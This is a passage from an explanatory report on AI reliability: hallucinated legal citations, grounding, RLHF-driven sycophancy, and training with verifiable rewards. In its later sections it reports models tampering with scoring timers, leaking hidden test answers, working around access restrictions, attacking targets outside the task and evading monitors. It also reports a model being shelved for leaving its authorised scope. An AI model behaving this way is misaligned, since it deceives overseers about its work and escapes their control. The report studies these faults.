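In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, examined the conduct of Steven Howe, a defence lawyer whose briefs came partly from CoCounsel. The cases he cited were real, but the court could not find some of his quotations in any relevant authority, according to the passages that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces. One brief claimed that the court had reversed a sentence enhancement that it had actually upheld in an earlier case. The Stanford definition counts this kind of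 error, but the companies' narrower promise does not cover it. Howe had left the checking to his staff, and the court held that citing real cases did not excuse him.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. His entries for late April 2026 include three invented cases in a filing linked to Protégé and seven in one linked to an unspecified LexisNexis product. An entry doesn't show when in a lawyer's work the false citation arose, and most entries don't list a tool.

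The total has grown quickly:

| Date | Decisions in the database |
|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | about 712 |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |

The first figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) and the last from Vaquill (2026), a legal software vendor. The figures imply about five new entries a day throughout 2026, compared with fewer than two a day in 2025. The tools have not necessarily become worse, because more people may be using them and judges may be looking harder. Nobody knows how many filings involved AI but contained no false citations. Many entries also concern people without a lawyer.

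National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark dispute in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. The reviews relied on similar systems, and all three failed to prevent the error, but looking up each case would have exposed all 14 fakes. The judge entered a default judgment against his client in February 2026 and ordered him in October to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

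UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

### A supported answer and a correct one

A retrieval system can also give a correct answer without using its documents. Lee, Joo and colleagues (2023), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?*, therefore argue that checking for the right answer is not enough. They require a model to use all the necessary knowledge in the documents and add nothing from elsewhere. In their example, a company asks a model about a job applicant's CV. The company would underrate the applicant if the model left out a qualification, and overrate them if it added one from its own memory.

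To score this, they break the text into short statements of one fact each. Precision is the share of the response's facts that the documents contain, and recall is the share of the necessary facts that the response includes. The score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a CV has four relevant facts and the response gives three of them plus two that are not in the CV, precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.67. The best model in the study's main comparison, a version of GPT-3.5, scored slightly lower, at 0.657.

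Lee and colleagues also rewrote well-known facts in the documents so that a model's memory would conflict with the text. Scores fell by 4.7 points on average, possibly because the models sometimes relied on what they had learned in pretraining. Adding passages that were related to the question but didn't help answer it lowered scores by 10.7 points. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the sizes of the drops are weak evidence about current models.

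The two-part test measures whether an answer follows from the documents, not whether it is true. Lexis+ AI once answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had abolished in 2022. The answer followed from the case it cited, which was real, had not been overturned, and described the law as it stood at the time. To correct the error, the model would have needed a newer document or its own knowledge of the later decision, and the second part of the test forbids using its own knowledge. A system that must stay strictly within its documents therefore depends entirely on how well the search works.

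The opposite case, a correct answer with bad support, seems to be common. In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to diagnose heart conditions from intensive care records and explain their reasoning. A separate model scored the reasoning against each part of the record, taking the probability that the part implied the reasoning and subtracting the probability that it contradicted the reasoning. They counted a correct diagnosis as supported if the strongest score was above 0.5, and as a "lucky guess" if it was below −0.5.

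Of the diagnoses from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, 25% were correct and supported, and 26% were lucky guesses. Larger models did not always do better: Google's Gemma model with 4 billion parameters had support for 66% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 63% for the 27-billion-parameter version. The scoring model may have mislabeled some supported diagnoses as lucky guesses, because a good diagnosis often combines several findings, while the score depends on the single part of the record that gave the strongest signal.

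A model that reaches correct diagnoses through shortcuts it learned in pretraining may overlook an unusual finding in a new record. The critics' worry about shortcuts therefore applies even when the model is given the relevant document.

### When the documents don't contain the answer

The Wilgarten question had no answer in the database. Hailey Joren and colleagues studied such cases in their 2024 paper *Sufficient Context*. They call a set of passages sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer. For example, a passage about a court's ruling is relevant to the question of who wrote the ruling, but it is insufficient if it doesn't name the judge.

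"Sufficient Context: A New Lens on Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems" found that large models of the time usually answered correctly when the retrieved passages were sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when they were not. Adding passages could even make a model less cautious. Google's Gemma answered about 10% of questions wrongly with no passages and about 66% with insufficient ones. Relevant text apparently acts as a cue that an answer is available, which is usually true in training examples. Errors fell when the system combined a judgement of whether the passages were sufficient with the model's own confidence, and declined to answer when the combined signal was weak.

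News is a harder test because the right answer can change overnight. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common. Attributions were missing, misleading or incorrect in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Some answers still named Francis as pope after his death. The broadcasters have an interest in how AI companies use their reporting, and the assistants have changed since the study. But as in the Stanford study, most of the problems were in the link between a claim and its source.

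Retrieval can also introduce new shortcuts after training. Some agents save notes on finished tasks and retrieve them when a similar task comes up. Suppose an airline's agent has notes on 20 refunds for flights to Paris, all approved because of a strike. When there is no strike, another customer asks for a refund on a Paris flight. The agent retrieves the notes and may approve this refund too, even though the destination had nothing to do with the earlier approvals. Tests of the model alone would miss this error because the correlation is in the notes. A developer can read and delete the notes, so this shortcut is easier to repair than one in the model's parameters.

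### Training models to give supported answers

Developers can teach a model to use its documents better by scoring its answers automatically and training it on the scores. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) call their version Ground-GRPO in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*. In the first stage, every question has an answer in the documents. A correct statement earns 0.5 points, a correct citation for it adds 0.5 and a wrong citation subtracts 0.5, so a correct statement with a wrong citation earns nothing, the same as a false statement. In the second stage, half the questions have no answer in the documents, and the model earns up to one point for declining to answer those.

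Sim and colleagues used a score out of 100 that averages correctness, citations and declining to answer when appropriate. Training raised it by an average of 11.5 points for reasoning models and 7 points for the others. In one test, an 8-billion-parameter model's score for declining appropriately rose from 42 to 67, and its citation score rose from 75 to 88.

Some models learned the wrong behavior. A version of Llama that had answered only 1% to 4% of questions began to answer all of them, including those it should have declined. On one set of questions, the correctness score of a small Qwen model without written reasoning fell from 62.5 to 51.3. All the models had at most 9 billion parameters.

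EvidenceRL gives points for a readable format, a correct answer and reasoning that the evidence supports. For the smallest Llama model, diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%, and a combined measure of diagnostic accuracy rose from 37.0 to 54.5. On bar exam questions, the share of a larger Llama model's correct answers that had support rose from 33% to 68%, which still left nearly a third without it. Overall accuracy rose much less, from about 57% to 61% by calculation from the published figures.

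The scoring formula may explain part of this. It gives 1 point for correct format, 1 for a correct answer and up to 2 for well-supported reasoning. A wrong diagnosis with fully supported reasoning gets 3 points, while a correct one whose reasoning the record flatly contradicts gets 2. Tamo and colleagues chose these weights to emphasise evidence, and a right answer reached for bad reasons can be dangerous. But a doctor might not want a model to learn to favour a well-argued wrong diagnosis over a poorly argued correct one.

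They also used the same kind of automatic check to train the model and to measure how well its reasoning fitted the evidence, so part of the improvement could come from the model learning what that check accepts. Independent human grading, like that in the Stanford study, would better show how much of the gain is real.

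## Feedback training: human approval and checkable answers

A model trained on scores learns to produce whatever raises its score. If a person gives the score, that may be an answer the person likes. If a program compares answers with a key, the model has to match the key or find a way to make the program report a match. Even so, feedback training is the strongest challenge to the critics' fourth premise because, unlike pretraining, it can reward a model for being right.

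### From comparisons to a reward

Preference data consist of requests, each with two responses and a record of which one a person preferred. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, describe the usual procedure. Developers first fine-tune the model on the preferred responses. They then train a reward model that gives every response a score r, on the assumption that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B is

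P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a response that leads by one point has a 73% probability. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The reward model that Li and colleagues used picked the preferred response in 69% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

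The language model then generates responses, and training raises the average value of

r − β × ln(new probability / old probability)

The old probability is the one the model gave the response before this stage. The second term penalizes responses that have become much more probable, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best trade-off multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between their rewards.

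This can turn people's mild preference for a response into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a user states a false belief and, before feedback training, the model agrees 20% of the time and otherwise corrects the user. If people prefer the agreeing response in 60% of comparisons, its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. With β = 1, the trained model would agree 27% of the time. With β = 0.1, a common setting, it would agree 94% of the time.

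### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April the company had seen that something was wrong and changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

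According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the weights of the reward signals can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 0.5 points above agreement, and the thumbs signal scores agreement 1 point above the correction. If the thumbs signal makes up a fifth of the total reward, the correction scores 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points higher overall. If it makes up two fifths, agreement scores 0.1 points higher.

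Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of ability and behaviour, and the results looked good. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the user trial and later called this the wrong decision.

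The user trial was poorly suited to catching the fault because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These measured much the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to get. Testing a classifier on data from the same source as its training set has the same weakness. The testers' unease was the only evidence from a different source.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's first, shorter statement, which blamed the problem on too much focus on "short-term feedback". A user can give a flattering answer a thumbs-up and later make a bad decision because of it, but the button records only the approval. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release tests and promised to hold back models for behavioural faults as well as dangerous abilities. Its explanation is its own early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment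 that separates the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes.

### Why raters prefer agreement

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause of sycophancy in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found sycophancy in all five chat assistants they tested. For example, an assistant would often abandon a correct answer when the user merely questioned it.

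In a public collection of human comparisons, agreement with the user's stated views was among the strongest predictors that people would choose a response. In a further test, both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written response that endorsed a misconception to one that corrected it.

Training on human approval can teach a model to flatter people even if its raters don't want flattery. Raters usually choose the true response when they can check it, but otherwise they have to go by tone, confidence and whether the response fits what they already believe. A model trained on their choices can therefore learn to give accurate answers to questions people can check and agreeable answers to the rest. Its errors would then be concentrated in the questions where users are least able to notice them.

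Feedback explains only part of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in models before reinforcement learning began, and further training increased some forms but not others. Pretraining text contains many examples of people agreeing with one another, and the responses that developers choose for fine-tuning may too.

### Five kinds of trustworthiness

Li and colleagues measured how preference training affects qualities that the raters were not specifically asked to judge. They trained four open models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, on about 100,000 comparisons of general helpfulness and harmlessness from a public Anthropic dataset. They tested each model before this training, after fine-tuning on the preferred responses, and after preference optimisation.

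| Quality | Test | Result of the whole procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Is this action against human morality? (983 actions, all wrong) | Models missed 57% before and 38% to 40% after |
| Toxicity | Continue about 1,200 sentences that invite offensive text | No clear change |
| Stereotypes | Do you agree with this statement? (1,152 biased statements) | Agreement rose from under 40% to over 80% |
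| Truthfulness | 817 multiple-choice questions | Accuracy fell by 25% on average |
| Privacy | Reveal personal details that the user had asked the model to protect | Leaks rose by 12% on average |

Fine-tuning on the preferred responses caused most of the damage to truthfulness and most of the increase in stereotypes. The comparison stage caused most of the privacy leaks, which Li and colleagues attribute to training that rewards compliance. The two stages had opposite effects on toxicity. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the preferred responses as highly toxic, so fine-tuning on them taught the model some toxicity. The detector rated 8.6% of the rejected responses as highly toxic, so learning from the comparisons removed some.

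The one clear improvement, on the ethics test, may partly reflect a greater tendency to say "yes". "Yes" is the right answer to every question on that test and the wrong answer to every question on the stereotype test. This tendency alone would make a model do better on ethics and worse on stereotypes, as these models did. Li and colleagues suggest that sycophancy explains the rise in stereotypes.

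The study tested small, old models, and companies now use data and rules chosen for safety as well as general preferences. It also used the same Anthropic dataset as Sharma and colleagues, so the two results are not fully independent. Still, they show that approval is a poor proxy for truth unless raters are also asked to judge truth. Cristianini's criticism of proxies applies here almost unchanged.

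### Reward for a right answer

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the human rater with a program. It compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The reasoning models mentioned earlier learned mainly this way.

A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, two successes in eight attempts give an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the model learns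 nothing from that problem.

This signal does not depend on what people usually write or on what they like to read. If the answer key is correct, the model gets no reward for repeating a common error from its pretraining text. The model can also discover methods that nobody demonstrated, because the program rewards any method that produces the right result.

The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a lucky guess scores as high as a proof. It also usually gives no credit for declining to answer, which creates the incentive to guess described in the section on birthdays.

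### The strongest evidence against the pessimists

Scores on difficult reasoning tests rose very quickly as developers expanded this kind of training. FrontierMath is a set of problems written by professional mathematicians and run by the research institute Epoch AI. Tier 4 is its hardest level. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 Tier 4 problems in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43.

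The two figures aren't perfectly comparable because Epoch's update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and a model can't get credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong. But the errors can't account for a rise from about 5% of problems solved to almost all of them.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules of a simple game-like environment by acting in it, without instructions. People can solve all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that manages the model's memory by a method OpenAI designed. The 62.7% score is the one to compare with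 the earlier 0.5%. In OpenAI's announcement of Astra, the foundation's Greg Kamradt praises how efficiently the model learns to solve new environments.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that later training only refines what a model absorbed from text. A rule that matched surface features of familiar problems would not solve research-level mathematics or find the rules of an unfamiliar game. Critics can reply that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the gain came from feedback training, since over the same months models also grew larger, pretraining data and software improved, and systems got more computing time per question. But every one of these systems began with pretraining on text, so the results count against the critics' conclusion whichever change produced the gain.

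High accuracy also guarantees some consistency. A model that solved 97.6% of attempts across repeated runs would score at least (2 × 0.976 − 1)² = 0.91 on outcome consistency, by the formula in the section on reliability. The guarantee applies only to problems like those in the test. Both tests also have results that a program can check, and this kind of training works best on such problems.

### More answers and more errors

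In April 2025, before most of these gains, OpenAI (2025) published a system card, a report on safety tests, for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Both had undergone large-scale reinforcement learning. One test, PersonQA, asks for publicly available facts about people. o3 gave more correct answers on PersonQA than the older reasoning model o1, and twice as many false ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Right minus wrong |
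|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 31 |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 26 |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | −12 |

The last two columns are based on the assumption that the card's "hallucination rate" is a share of all questions. The card's SimpleQA results support this, because right and wrong answers add up to 99% or 100% for the two new models. Out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o1 would have scored higher.

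OpenAI describes the same pattern, notes that o3 makes more claims overall, and says the cause needs more research. The comparison can't show that reinforcement learning alone was the cause, because o1 was also trained with it. Willison doubted that the result deserved its many headlines, since OpenAI seemed to have published no further details of PersonQA.

Later models did better. In *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, gpt-5-thinking made at least one major false claim in 4.8% of its responses, compared with 22.0% for o3. The number of correct claims per response fell only slightly, from 7.7 to 7.2. Both models could search the web in this test, so it is weaker evidence than PersonQA of how a model performs from memory alone.

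The trend since then has been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) evaluates the model on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because each response made more claims. For example, if a response makes ten claims and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95^10 = 40%. If the risk per claim falls by 23% but the response makes thirteen claims, that chance is still 40%.

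OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model, on a similar set of conversations. The hallucination sections of these two newer cards do not include PersonQA, so its results can't be tracked from o3 to the present.

### A label that triggers a search

Feedback training can also create a new shortcut. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with two tools, a web search and a program that runs Python code. Of the 1,000 training questions, half were factual and benefited from a search, while the rest were mathematical and benefited from code. The reward depended only on the final answer.

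In each experiment the researchers added an irrelevant cue, such as a label resembling a web-index reference, to all the factual questions. They then tested the trained model on mathematics problems with and without the cue. The table gives how often the model searched the web, which these problems don't require.

| Cue used in training | Hard problems: without cue | with cue | School problems: without cue | with cue |
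|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| The word "reference" as a tag | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% |
| Instruction about the answer's format | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |

The cue was redundant, because anyone can tell a mathematics problem from a factual question by reading it. The model still picked it up, whereas the learner in the worked example at the start of this report favoured its cue because it predicted better than the cause.

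Checking final answers would often miss the fault. The web-index label lowered accuracy on school problems only from 84.4% to 83.0%, because the model could search, ignore the result and still calculate correctly. The format instruction did more harm, lowering accuracy from 93.4% to 81.6%.

The effect depended on how strong the correlation was. The format instruction raised searches on hard problems by 21.7 percentage points when all training examples with that cue were factual. The increase was 11.7 points when 80% of them were factual, and zero when 70% were. As with the coloured digits, enough exceptions in the training data removed the shortcut.

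Adding programming cues to the mathematics questions did not produce a similar rise in needless use of Python. During training, the model had improved a great deal on factual questions but hardly at all on mathematics. Yang and colleagues infer that a model forms such a shortcut only for a tool it has learned to use well, so a model could become more prone to shortcuts as it becomes more capable. When they added programming cues to the factual questions, searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 points, so the meaning of the cue also matters.

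They fixed this by scoring each decision to use a tool. Another language model judged whether each call was necessary, and each unnecessary call lowered the reward by half a point. Needless searches fell to almost zero with or without the cue, and accuracy did not drop. Developers could do this without knowing the cue, but they would need to know which decision to supervise. The evidence comes from one small model trained for only 30 steps, with a single run for each condition, so the exact thresholds may not hold elsewhere.

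### Cheating as a shortcut to the reward

A model rewarded for passing a test can also earn the reward by tampering with the test. Before o3's release, METR asked it to make a calculation run faster on a graphics processor. According to OpenAI's system card, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. In some of these, it replaced the timing functions so that they would record a very short running time. Across all tasks, METR found attempts at this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, in about 1% of runs.

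Cheating fits this report's definition of a shortcut. During training, passing the tests usually correlates with doing the work, so a model may learn to pass them by any available means. The correlation breaks in use, where a faster timer reading is useless to the customer unless the program actually runs faster.

Hard tasks encourage cheating because honest attempts rarely succeed. Suppose a success earns one point, and a model can solve a task honestly in 10% of attempts or trick the scorer in 60%. If the developers detect a share s of cheating attempts and give them zero, cheating earns 0.6 × (1 − s) on average, which is more than honesty's 0.1 until they detect about 83%. If each detected attempt also loses a point, cheating earns 0.6 × (1 − s) − s, and detecting 32% is enough to make honesty score higher. On an easy task that the model solves honestly 90% of the time, cheating scores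 lower even if it is never detected.

The problem had grown by June 2026, when METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted these attempts:

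| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the first result with that of the older Claude Opus 4.6, and the last with nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR considers none of the three robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate what the model could have done without cheating, and excluding those attempts removes all the data on several informative long tasks. METR relied partly on other evidence to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

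METR observed the cheating in tests and did not trace it to particular rewards in training. It notes that the wording of tasks and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information, but METR reports that the company's review did not change the findings.

Developers can make cheating costly, and OpenAI did so when it trained Astra. Its system card compares the two models at their highest reasoning setting, without the safeguards that normally surround them:

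| Behaviour in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a second model's refusal to approve a command | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around an access restriction or similar warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra's training had ended. It built the third after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face while working on similar security problems. OpenAI did not train Astra on planted targets of this kind, so penalizing cheating on other tasks seems to have reduced cheating in new situations as well, which goes beyond correcting one known shortcut. Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs in the third test, so in most runs it failed without cheating.

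A model that never fails in a test may still fail in use, as the card warns. It could also get a perfect result by hiding its failures. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol cheated openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If later models cheated much less, METR would worry that training had taught them to avoid detection. Astra's card reports that the model is less likely than Sol to reveal misconduct in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to try. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

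### Paying for honest confidence

Rewards can also improve the other route to reliability, which is to recognise doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q, between 0 and 1, along with each answer. They used the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the squared error used in the Brier score. A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81.

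Suppose an answer has a probability p of being correct. The expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

which is highest when q = p, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the score. For p = 0.3, the model expects 0.09 if it states 30% and −0.40 if it states 100%. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward would give 0.3 in both cases. At the best value of q, the expected reward is p², so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

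Other penalties for misplaced confidence may not have this second property. If the logarithmic penalty from pretraining replaced the squared error, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model could do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns zero.

Damani and colleagues compared this reward with the ordinary one on a 7-billion-parameter model. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, the expected calibration error was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with the new one, while accuracy was about the same. On mathematics problems, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The new reward also improved calibration on kinds of question that were not in the training data, though less completely, whereas the ordinary reward tended to make it worse.

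This is direct evidence that feedback need not make a model overconfident. The reward also favours discrimination if the model has any information that separates its successes from its failures. The section on reliability described two agents with 70% accuracy. Under this reward, the one that always states 70% would earn 0.49 on average, and the one with better discrimination would earn 0.67.

Rewarding a model for matching its confidence to its accuracy does not make it decline to answer. When asked for a stranger's birthday, the model scores best by naming a date and stating a confidence of 0.3%, so the surrounding software would have to withhold the answer. The reward can also match confidence to accuracy only on the questions used in training, so a model that relies on a shortcut could still be overconfident when the shortcut fails.

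### Can feedback make truth the aim?

The critics also object, more basically, that a text predictor is not trying to say what is true. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) accept much of this for a model that has only been pretrained, but argue that feedback can change that.

Hofweber and colleagues start their argument from what makes something a belief. They call truth the standard of correctness for belief, which means that a false belief is defective. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not.

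Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that a language model's internal states represent the world. In pretraining, the function of these states is to help predict text. A simple but false picture of the world would serve that function if it predicted the text well, so truth is not the standard even for a model with a world model. Feedback can then reward truthful responses. Training keeps the states that contribute to truthfulness, and truth becomes part of their function. They argue that the states may then count as beliefs.

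If this is right, a demand for consistency follows, because two contradictory beliefs can't both be true. The researchers propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a statement. They ask whether it is the case and compare the probabilities of the possible replies:

strength of belief = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

If a model gives 60% to "yes" and its equivalents, 15% to "no" and its equivalents, and the rest to other replies, the strength is 0.8. For the opposite statement, it should be 0.2. A sycophantic model would fail a related check because its answer would change with the opinion of the person asking. According to the paper, the measure would not work for a model that had learned to lie.

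The argument depends on what the feedback rewards. Human raters can reward only what they believe is true, as Hofweber and colleagues themselves point out. The GPT-4o case makes this problem more serious, because a user's thumbs-up may not express any belief about truth. By the same reasoning used to argue that other models' states aim at truth, states selected for earning approval would aim at pleasing users. Rewarding answers that match a correct answer key in mathematics comes much closer to rewarding truth, provided that the model can't get the reward by reading the key.

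A system can also have an aim without achieving it. Von Osten rewarded Hans for correct sums, so one could say that the purpose of the horse's responses was to get sums right, but they still tracked the questioner's posture. The argument about belief is therefore a reply to the claim that these systems cannot have anything to do with truth, but experiments are still needed to show whether a particular model's answers stay right when a correlation breaks.

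Hofweber and colleagues suggest that a model could also come to aim at truth through perception, for example if images from a camera corrected its internal states. They note a similar difficulty here, since a camera shows only how things appear.

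## Training on images and robot actions

Some critics think that no amount of feedback on text can make a system reliable if it has only processed text, because it has no connection to the things the text describes. They expect perception and action to supply that connection. Developers now train vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and robot policies, which turn camera images and instructions into movements, so researchers can test whether perception and action remove shortcuts.

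### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, a question he called the symbol grounding problem. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) retells his main example. A person who knows no Chinese has a dictionary that explains Chinese characters only in other Chinese characters. They can look up any character and copy out its entry, and an observer might think they knew the language, but they never learn what any character stands for.

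Harnad concluded that some symbols must get their meaning from a relation to the world outside the system. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) summarises his view that without this relation, the symbols' meaning is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", like the meaning of words in a book. Once some symbols are grounded, others can get their meaning from them. For example, someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses and movement, from indirect grounding, through words.

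Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages over an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, though it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. The octopus handles small talk well, but when the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

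According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Bender and Koller define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks or bytes. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what the speaker intends. The cable carries only form in this sense, so it is almost true by definition that the octopus never receives the meaning.

However, the definitions don't imply that the octopus's advice will be bad. The argument must also show that no pattern in past messages could produce a useful reply to a new situation. This is a claim about distribution shift, and whether it is true depends on the messages. If the islanders had once discussed keeping wild pigs away with sharpened poles, the octopus might do well. A language model's training text contains a lot of advice about bears. Othello-GPT produced legal moves even on boards that no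 game could reach. The octopus argument is therefore much stronger for events unlike anything in the text than for emergencies in general.

### Referring to Peano and being right about him

One reply is that a model's words can be connected to the world through the people who wrote its training text. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as the word's history in a community. Suppose Lucy has picked up the name "Peano" from other people, has never met the mathematician, and has only one belief about him, which is false. She can still use the name to refer to him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in a model's training text have a similar history, which may be enough for the model's words to refer.

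*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that externalism doesn't imply this. Lucy may succeed because she intends to refer to whoever the others were talking about, and it is disputed whether language models have such intentions.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training can connect a system's internal states to the world. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains their view, these states can be about things in the world because of their causal history, and feedback from people can supply such a history. They add that some models may achieve this in limited domains without feedback, but they don't claim that the models understand language. Their argument resembles Hofweber and colleagues' claim that feedback can make internal states aim at truth, but Coelho Mollo and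 Millière are concerned with what the states are about.

Even if these replies succeed, they don't show that a model is reliable. Lucy refers to Peano and is wrong about him. When DeepSeek-V3 gave Adam Kalai's birthday as 3 July, the answer was false only because it was about Kalai. Conversely, a pocket calculator is reliable about sums, though few people would say its symbols refer to anything except through its users. The debate about reference therefore doesn't settle the critics' fourth premise, which depends on whether a model with access to the world uses what it perceives when that conflicts with what is usual.

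### Animals with an extra leg

In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a pretrained language model processes these together with the question. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five such models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, would count what was in a picture or give the usual number.

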